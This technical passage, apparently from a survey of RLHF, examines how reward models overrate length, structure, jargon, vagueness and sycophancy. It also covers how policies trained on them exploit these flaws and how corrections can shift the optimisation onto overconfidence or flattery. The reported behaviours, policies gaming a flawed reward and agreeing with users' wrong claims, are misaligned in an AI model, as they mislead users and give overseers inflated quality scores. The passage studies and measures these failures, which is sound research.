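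Simple checks catch many of these failures. Token counts should match across the two versions unless length is the feature under test. A reader who doesn't know the test's purpose can list the differences between the versions, and a second reader can count the claims in each. The reward difference between the original and the second rewrite shows how much the rewriter's side effects change the reward.

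The result also depends on the starting answers. Reber and colleagues distinguish between the effect of removing a feature from answers that have it and the effect of adding it to answers that lack it, and the two can differ substantially. The policy's own answers that have the feature are the most relevant for explaining what the policy has already done, because KL is an average over the policy's samples.

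### A worked example with 200 pairs

In an invented example, the two responses in each of 200 pairs differ only in whether they use bullet points. The reward model scores the bulleted version higher in 150 pairs (75%), while human judges prefer it in 104 (52%), a gap of 23 percentage points.

A share p measured on n pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.1 points for the reward model and 3.5 for the judges. If the two sets of choices are unrelated, the gap has a standard error of √(3.1² + 3.5²) = 4.7 points and a 95% interval of 14 to 32 points.

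Since both sets of choices concern the same pairs, the exact error depends on how often they clash. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the reward model chose bullets, and c the number in which only the judges did. Then

gap = (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With the totals above, b − c is always 46. The standard error is 3.0 points if the reward model's and people's choices disagree as little as possible (b = 46, c = 0) and 5.8 points if they disagree as much as possible (b = 96, c = 50). Even with the larger standard error, the gap is about four standard errors from zero, so the reward model clearly favours bullets more often than people do.

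It is less clear that people are indifferent. The interval around their 52% runs from 45% to 59%, and narrowing it to three points either side would take about 1,070 pairs. This uncertainty matters a great deal when β is small. Suppose the reward model gives bullets an average of 0.40 more, β is 0.1, and the reference model uses bullets in 20% of answers. Treating format as a single choice, and converting human preferences into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, gives these optimal policies:

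| Source of the reward | Reward for bullets | Answers with bullets | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.40 | 93% | 1.27 |
| People, if 52% prefer bullets | 0.08 | 36% | 0.07 |
| People, if 59% prefer bullets | 0.36 | 90% | 1.15 |

If 52% is right, nearly all of the 1.27 nats follows the flaw, but if the true figure is 59%, people's own preferences would have produced most of the divergence. Two hundred pairs are therefore enough to detect the flaw but not to measure how much divergence it caused.

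### Five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, asked both questions about five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

Each feature had 100 queries. For length, structure and jargon, these were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The sycophancy queries expressed an opinion, and the vagueness queries asked about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the feature. The two rewrites formed the pair.

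Three people judged each pair. Most were online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs.

| Feature | Reward models choose the version with more of it | People choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
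| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Length and vagueness are reward-model flaws by the two-question test, but structure is not, since people liked it as much as the reward models did. The reward models and the human majority disagreed on only 12.6% of the structure pairs, compared with over half of the jargon and vagueness pairs.

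Jargon has the same 26-point gap in win rates between models and people as length, but the consequences for a policy are different, and the gap alone does not predict that a policy will shift. The reward models chose jargon about half the time, which suggests that they barely reward adding it. They don't penalize it either, so jargon could still increase alongside something they do reward.

On sycophancy, the models and the human majority disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, even though their overall rates were similar. Two judges choosing at random would disagree half the time, and the human judgements were themselves inconsistent. The study's agreement score, which counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, was 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Random votes between two answers would score 75%, or slightly less if some judges call a tie. Overall rates such as 60.1%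 against 33.7% are therefore better evidence of a flaw than the pair-by-pair disagreement.

Some pairs probably differed in more than the intended feature. The paper's length example is an answer about exercise, and the longer version adds new information about kinds of exercise, daily duration and an effect on cortisol. In its vagueness example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is in ordinary paragraphs. The reward models' preference for structure could therefore explain part of their apparent preference for vagueness. A double rewrite can't correct this, because the extra structure appears only when the rewriter makes an answer vague.

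The appendix also appears to contain a copying error. The instruction printed for removing structure is actually one for removing agreeable language. If the experiment had used it, both versions would have kept their lists, and one version's win rate of nearly 90% would be hard to explain.

### The link to training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. Annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it.

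Jargon is another feature that correlates with quality. In ordinary data, people chose the answer with jargon slightly more often than not, but they chose it only 20.9% of the time when the answers differed in little else. Perhaps the writers who used technical terms also tended to know the subject. A reward model trained on the ordinary data can't directly distinguish using technical terms from knowing the subject.

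On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices. But for length, vagueness and sycophancy, annotators' choices in the training data correlated with the feature about as much as people's choices on the rewritten pairs did. Simple imbalances in the data therefore explain the preference for structure better than the preferences for length and vagueness.

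To test whether training data could change the reward models' preferences, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added it to the losing answer. They fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, and mixed in some ordinary pairs for structure and jargon. The models then chose vague answers 29.8 points less often, jargon 25.8 points less and longer answers 15.2 points less. Disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, which is well within the margin of error.

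They also applied the correction to structure, even though people had liked it as much as the models did. Afterwards, the models chose it 10 points less often, and their disagreement with people rose by 4.7 points, which was also within the margin of error. Comparing the models' preferences with people's first would have shown that this feature needed no correction.

### Which biases persist in recent reward models

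In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from Skywork's second generation, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model based on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used grade-school maths problems, where a solution can grow without its answer changing. Each problem had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). A reward model should prefer the concise and verbose correct solutions to the wrong one equally often.

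| Reward model | Picks the concise correct solution | Picks the verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct from incorrect text when the lengths are similar, and its 83.7% comes from preferring the longer text. The four newer models prefer the shorter text. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curation that overcorrected for a preference for length.

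Part of the drop may instead come from faulty or confusing steps, since an 8B language model wrote the verbose solutions and a longer explanation gives it more chances to include one. Judges might also consider a 477-word solution to a school problem worse than a 171-word one. But neither reason would justify choosing a solution with the wrong answer.

A penalty on verbosity in maths does not carry over to other prompts. Weng and colleagues and Yin and colleagues used Skywork-Llama-8B in the length experiments described earlier, and answers grew longer in several of those runs. Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of a set of general user requests and measured the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same request. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation was +0.13 on these requests and +0.02 on maths. Both are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues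 found in 2023, though the prompts and the answering models differ. The test should therefore use the kind of prompts the policy was trained on.

Other biases persisted too:

- **Uncertainty:** accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt, in line with the earlier evidence on hedging.
- **Sycophancy:** on questions that a reward model got right unaided, it sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.
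- **Position:** accuracy depended on where the correct option stood in a list, and the newer models tended to favour the first option over the last.
- **Model style:** rewards were higher for text that certain language models found especially likely, compared with other language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.37 for one pair of models.

The last result is another reason to rewrite twice. If a reward model gives higher scores to the rewriter's style, every rewritten answer gains an advantage over an original written by someone else.

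Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each bias by finding and deleting a single direction in a reward model's internal activations that tracked the feature. For length, this raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. It lowered the DeBERTa model's accuracy from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that the model had relied only on length. The method failed for sycophancy because deleting the direction for agreement with wrong suggestions also tended to reduce agreement with right ones.

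### Evaluations that control for length and style

Building pairs is slow, so many studies correct for length statistically instead. The best-known example, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), is designed to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

A version of GPT-4 compares the model's answers with the baseline's on 805 instructions. A regression then predicts the probability of a win as

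σ(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term),

where the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. Setting the length difference to zero removes the middle term and gives the corrected win rate.

The correction makes AlpacaEval much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, its win rate against its ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Open models trained with RLHF were among those that lost the most places in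 the ranking.

The correction can remove real quality along with padding. In a hypothetical case, an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and φ is 0.6. If the other terms are zero, the uncorrected win probability is 61% and the corrected one is 50%. This correction is right if the extra text is filler, but it removes a real gain if the text adds facts that the baseline left out, because the length term counts only characters or tokens.

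AlpacaEval's length regression can also extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model to estimate the effect of length, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. A policy whose answers have nearly tripled in length, like the Qwen3-4B policy of Li, Lou and colleagues, may rarely write one as short as the baseline's. Its corrected win rate then depends on the shape of the curve the regression assumes. The 2024 paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers to fill the gap.

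Removing the average effect of length across all prompts can leave an effect within each prompt. Only the within-prompt effect influences the policy, because the optimum depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested a correction of this kind, which Huang and colleagues had published for reward models. Across prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the five reward models.

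Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that controlling for length and markdown formatting changed the model rankings, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added controls for emojis and emotional tone. Arena acknowledges that the analysis is observational, so a positive tone may accompany better answers. As with other features that correlate with quality, only comparing pairs of answers with the same content can separate the effect of tone from that of quality.

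*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on human votes from Arena, using only votes in which the voter rejected the response that style favored. Five unmodified reward models agreed with the voter between 20.3% and 50.7% of the time. These scores are low partly because the selection leaves out every vote in which style and the voter agreed, so even a reward model that gave style exactly the weight voters do would score badly. The spread between models is more informative, since it suggests that some rely on style much more than others.

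### Judges that share the bias

The test can fail if a language model replaces the human judges. If the automated judge also prefers bullets in 75% of the 200 invented pairs, the gap disappears and the flaw looks like a real preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their answer pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well as to the reward models. The three LLMs chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The LLMs also disagreed sharply with people on length and vagueness, the two features on which the reward models were clearly flawed. An LLM judge would therefore have tended to approve the shifts that people rejected, and on sycophancy it would have been a worse guide than the reward models.

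*Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of such judges with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation. Any automated judge therefore needs checking against human judgements on the feature in question. A few hundred human judgements on matched pairs are enough to reveal a large bias.

Human judges can share the bias if they work quickly. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The test therefore needs judges who know something about the subject and have time to check facts.

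### Whether style is itself quality

One could object that the test uses the wrong definition of quality. If style is part of what people value, as Lambert argues, a reward model that favours it is working as intended. LMSYS makes a similar point about Arena votes, which reflect a response's style as well as its content.

Lambert's best example is Starling Beta, a chat model from 2024 that rose ten places in Chatbot Arena after PPO training. Its answers got longer, but he thinks the length helped the people voting. He is more critical of other models of the period, which he describes as tuned for chattiness in ways that hurt their mathematics and coding.

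The two-question test is compatible with much of this, since it doesn't require style to be worthless. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people overwhelmingly preferred the structured answers, which supports Lambert's view. But they chose the longer version only a third of the time, so whether style counts as quality depends on the feature.

The real disagreement is over which human preferences count. Lambert notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to users who evaluate them quickly. A quick vote records that feeling, and a careful reading may not bear it out. Four kinds of evidence would help separate a real benefit from a first impression:

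- **Time:** give the same pairs to one group for a quick vote and to another with time to check the claims. A preference that fades on careful reading was an impression.
- **Use:** give each reader one version and a task, such as answering questions about the text or following its instructions. If formatting helps people take in information, they should be faster or make fewer mistakes.
- **Repetition:** measure the preference again after weeks of use. A phrase that pleases once may grate by the hundredth time, as "delve" seems to have done.
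- **Price:** pair a well-styled answer that contains an error with a plain one that doesn't. People may value style and still not accept a wrong answer in exchange for it.

The last comparison matters most for RLHF, because a reward model scores style and correctness on a single scale and the policy trades one against the other. In the maths test of Fein and colleagues, which makes this kind of comparison, the AllenAI reward model preferred the wrong solution 44% of the time when the correct one was verbose. A reader may well prefer shorter solutions, but would still want the correct one.

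## Changing the reward or the penalty to see which shifts disappear

Matched pairs can show that a reward model overvalues bullet points, but not that this is why a policy uses more of them. To find the cause, a researcher can retrain from the same reference model with one change to the reward or the penalty, then compare the two policies' divergence by position and by style class. If a shift disappears when a feature is no longer rewarded, the reward for that feature caused it. If careful judges also like the new answers at least as much as the old ones, rewarding the feature was a mistake.

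The optimal-policy formula gives the expected result. Writing it for the original reward r and the corrected reward r′, then subtracting, gives

log π′(y|x) − log π(y|x) = [r′(x, y) − r(x, y)]/β − a constant for the prompt.

At the optimum, the two policies differ only because of the correction. Real runs also differ by random seed, so each version of the reward needs several runs.

### Why raising β is a weak test

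The easiest change is to raise β, but this divides all reward differences by the same factor, whether or not people would endorse them. In the earlier bullets-and-prose example, the reward model gives bullets an extra point and the reference model uses them 20% of the time. Suppose people don't value the bullets, and the reward model also gives an extra point to correct answers, which the reference model produces half the time, whether or not it uses bullets.

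| Run | Correct answers | Answers with bullets | KL from correctness, in nats | KL from bullets, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Original reward, β = 0.5 | 88% | 65% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Original reward, β = 1.5 | 66% | 33% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| No reward for bullets, β = 0.5 | 88% | 20% | 0.33 | 0 |

Tripling the penalty coefficient β removes most of the bullets and most of the gain in correctness, whereas correcting the reward removes only the bullets. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty in real runs, its effect was similarly unselective.

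Raising β can help show whether the reward drives a shift at all. At the optimum, the change in a feature's log-odds is inversely proportional to β. If that change stays the same when β triples, the cause may be the loss function, or training may have stopped far from the optimum.

Correcting a reward can also accidentally act like a change in β. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. A correction that halves every score therefore preserves the rankings but has the same effect as doubling β. Comparing the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction reveals the change in scale. GRPO is an exception because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels a uniform rescaling.

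### Removing style signals from the reward model

Shinoda and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They find neurons whose activations rise or fall with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and overlap with the words of the prompt. When the model scores an answer, they set these neurons to their median values, which removes the information the neurons carry about style. They edit 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a small reward model, and 0.085% in FsfairX.

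Each reward model then picked the best and worst of five answers to 60,000 prompts, and the researchers trained Gemma-2-9b-it on these pairs with DPO. They also tried a simple penalty of 0.001 per character. The table gives average counts in the answers of the policies trained with GRM:

| Source of the preference labels | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
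| None (model before DPO) | 1,323 | 7.80 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
| GRM | 1,538 | 8.62 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| GRM with edited neurons | 1,511 | 7.85 | 0.49 | 20.1 |
| GRM with length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 0.66 | 18.3 |

Editing the neurons removed 94% of the increase in paragraph breaks, but only 13% of the increase in length and 17% of the increase in bold. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval stayed about the same, at 59.2% against 58.8%. Paragraph breaks therefore come closest to passing the test for a flaw, although a language model judged the win rate.

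The result for bold text is uninformative because the edit barely changed the labels. GRM chose the answer with more bold in 65.3% of pairs before the edit and 65.0% after it. With FsfairX, the edit did not reduce the preference for longer answers, and the policy's answers stayed the same length. A shift that survives a correction is weak evidence about its cause unless the correction changed the reward. Partial corrections raise the same problem. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports the lowest correlation between reward and length among the methods it compares, but it is still 0.468, compared with 0.533 for an ordinary reward model.

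The length penalty had the opposite problem. GRM chose the longer answer in 55% of pairs without the penalty and in only 26% with it. The policy's answers became shorter than before DPO, and exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer. That rise was unexpected given the labels, because the penalty had made GRM less likely to choose the answer with more exclamation marks. It could be noise, and the same penalty on FsfairX left exclamation marks unchanged.

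### Rescaling the reward by length

Li, Lou and colleagues designed group relative reward rescaling (GR³) to prevent the doubling of answer length described earlier. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt. GR³ multiplies each answer's reward, which lies between 0 and 1, by

1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group).

With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. The usual alternative is to subtract a fixed amount per token, which lets a policy raise its reward by writing shorter answers even when they are bad. Multiplying the reward instead makes this gain smaller for bad answers. Halving the length of an average-length answer adds about 0.10 if its original reward is 0.9, but only 0.01 if it is 0.1.

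α was set to the largest value that almost never gave a negative advantage to an answer with the group's top reward and average length. With α = 1, answers became much shorter but improved less.

The table gives benchmark scores, with mean length in tokens in brackets:

| Model and benchmark | Before RL | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
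| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

Trained with GR³, Qwen3-8B gained 15.6 points on Arena-Hard-Auto while its answers grew by only seven tokens. This is good evidence that most of the extra length under GRPO was unnecessary, at least by the standards of the automated judges. It is weaker evidence that the reward model caused the extra length by overrating long answers, because GR³ lowers the reward for long answers either way.

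The constant length also doesn't show what did change. The 15.6 points may reflect better content, another style that the reward model and the judge both favor, or a mix of the two. Separating them would require measuring the policy's KL by style class and having people judge its answers.

### When another shift takes its place

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether correcting one bias can make another worse, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps at β = 0.02, using a Skywork reward model and general user prompts. The reference model was the same instruction-tuned model before GRPO, so the comparison leaves out the effects of its earlier SFT. They subtracted λ points from each reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran four seeds at each setting.

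They then asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions and had it state the probability that each answer was right. They also measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions and how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

| Measure | Before RL | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
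| Trivia accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the length penalty set to λ = 8, the answers were shorter, but the policy was more confident and more often wrong. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. They propose that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, while reward models already score confident answers higher.

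The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this mechanism. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policy's more confident answers. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52.

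There was also little length bias to correct. RL without the penalty had added only 12 tokens, and Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model slightly penalised verbose maths solutions. At λ = 4, where length returned to about its starting value, the signs of overconfidence were borderline statistically significant. Clear damage appeared only when the penalty made answers much shorter than they were originally.

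#### How a correction can increase another bias

A simple model shows how substitution can occur. Suppose length and confidence follow bell curves across the reference model's answers, with a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. Measure both in standard deviations, set β to 1, and let the reward model give one point per standard deviation of each. The optimal policy then shifts each feature by its own reward plus the correlation times the other feature's reward:

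| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confidence only | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.5 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the shift in confidence, even though the reward for confidence has not changed. The reward for length had been pulling the policy towards longer answers, which hedge more. The total KL is the same in both runs, so the training log would show no difference.

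With a correlation of +0.5, the same correction would reduce the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. The side effect therefore depends on the reference model as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues use a similar setting to prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction worked. They construct four reference models for which every such score is identical, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each answer. With one model, the correction works without side effects. With the other three, it improves quality but increases another bias, increases another bias without improving quality, or lowers quality.

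Lamparth and colleagues found a correlation like this in real answers. They examined 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a personal conflict. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although the GRPO runs showed no significant change in how often policies gave in to users.

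Researchers rarely check for such effects. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting these biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve of them trained or selected policies and found an improvement but did not track a stated set of other biases.

If changing the reward or the penalty makes the length shift disappear, that can show that the reward for length caused the lengthening. But the KL may now come from another feature that people don't value. To call the correction a success, researchers also need to find that judged quality held or improved and that no other such feature grew. They can check for that growth only in the features they measure.

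### Penalties that vary by token

Changing the penalty at chosen positions could show where divergence is useful. If position t has its own coefficient β_t, and each position has its own reward r_t, the optimum satisfies

log π\*(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t) = r_t/β_t − a constant for the position.

A smaller β_t therefore allows a larger log-ratio. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) trains GPT-2 on simple arithmetic and weakens the penalty at "critical tokens", where the model has to make decisions outside its pretraining data, which encourages exploration there. The result suggests that useful divergence can occur at a few tokens, but the evidence comes from one small model and a task with definite answers.

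Zhao and colleagues designed Se-DPO to allow more divergence at tokens with large, reliable log-ratios. They give these log-ratios more weight in the DPO loss and describe this as a weaker penalty, but their formula implies a stronger one. Rearranged, it makes the reward equal to β_t times the log-ratio, plus a constant, so the weight is the penalty coefficient β_t itself. Ignoring the constant, a token with a reward of 0.2 has an optimal log-ratio of 2 nats at β_t = 0.1 but only 1 nat at β_t = 0.2. However, a larger weight also gives the token a stronger gradient early in training, so its log-ratio may still change more in a short run.

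*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also gives important tokens more weight, but treats the weight as a stricter penalty, as the algebra implies. It argues that important tokens need a stricter penalty because they dominate the reward and are therefore the easiest to exploit.

Se-DPO's results leave open which tokens should be allowed to diverge. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and one set of preference labels, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 40.8% to 50.6% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 36.2% to 43.3%. But its score on MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. A version that kept the token weights fixed during training reached 41.2% on AlpacaEval, barely better than DPO's 40.8%.

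Whether to loosen or tighten the penalty at influential tokens depends on the reward. Loosening it helps the policy find correct answers if the reward comes from a reliable checker, but lets the policy exploit the flaws in a flawed reward model. One could test this in RLHF by raising β only at the first few tokens of each response. If the reward score then fell but human judgements did not, the policy had been using the divergence at the opening to exploit a flaw in the reward model. The policy might also move the same habit later in the response, for instance by starting its list after an introductory sentence, so the whole response needs measuring again.

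### Leaving frequent tokens out of the DPO score

In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether DPO needs to learn directly from the most common tokens. They counted the tokens in 4,000 preference pairs and excluded from the DPO score every token type that made up more than 0.2% of the total. This excluded about 50 types, mostly function words, punctuation, line breaks and Markdown markers. The tokens stayed in the text, so the model could still read them as context.

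For the Llama 3 tokeniser, these types cover 36% of the positions in held-out responses. They appear in similar numbers in chosen and rejected answers, so their identity is weak evidence of which answer is better. When a reward model was given only the frequent tokens of two answers, it agreed with human labels 51.7% of the time, close to chance. It agreed 61.4% of the time with those tokens deleted, and 67.8% with the full answers. But a string of function words makes no sense by itself, so the 51.7% result doesn't show that these words are unimportant in a sentence.

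The method raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the result for Llama depended heavily on the number of masked types:

| Types left out of the score | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.4% |
| About 25 | 48.2% |
| About 50 | 53.1% |
| About 100 | 42.7% |
| 50 chosen at random | 50.2% |

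If frequent tokens only added noise, leaving out 25 of them should have helped a little. The random mask is also a weak control, because 50 random types rarely occur. Using a Qwen tokeniser, Saini and colleagues found that it takes about 20,900 random types to cover as many positions as the 52 frequent ones. Training with a random mask of that size would be a fairer comparison.

The result suggests that DPO can improve answers without learning directly from Markdown markers and common words, but it does not show that divergence at those tokens is useless. Giving a token's log-ratio zero weight removes both the reward and the penalty on it, and training on other tokens still changes the shared weights. A policy trained with these tokens masked could therefore use more bold text than before. Measuring per-token KL on the masked types after training would show whether it does.

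### The order of the tests

The cheap tests come first, because they can show that a training run would be uninformative.

1. Measure the original policy's KL by position and style class, with at least two seeds. The difference between seeds is the smallest effect that later comparisons can detect.
2. Use matched pairs to check that the reward model favours the feature and careful judges do not.
3. Correct the reward, then score several of the policy's own answers to each prompt. Check that the preference for the feature has shrunk within prompts and has not reversed.
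4. Sample several answers per prompt from the reference model and select the best under each reward. This previews the effect on length, style and quality without training.
5. Retrain with the corrected reward, keeping the prompts, β, number of steps and seeds the same. Repeat with a second reference model if possible, since side effects can depend on it.
6. If quality falls, apply only part of the correction. An improvement at some intermediate strength means the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the correction probably removed something people valued.
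7. Run the original reward at a higher β, chosen to match the corrected run's total KL. If both runs lose the same shifts, the correction may have acted only as a stronger penalty.
8. Change the penalty or mask at token level last, because these changes affect several features at once.

For every run, log the following:

| Quantity | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Total KL, KL per token and mean length | A smaller average caused only by longer answers |
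| KL by position and style class | Divergence that has moved instead of disappearing |
| Frequency of lists, bold, hedges, confident claims and agreement with the user | Growth in a feature that the correction did not target |
| Scores under the original and corrected rewards, with standard deviations | A correction that failed, or one that acted like a change in β |
| Human preference and factual accuracy | Loss of something useful |
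| KL between the corrected and original policies | A correction that did nothing, or a change that the other measures missed |
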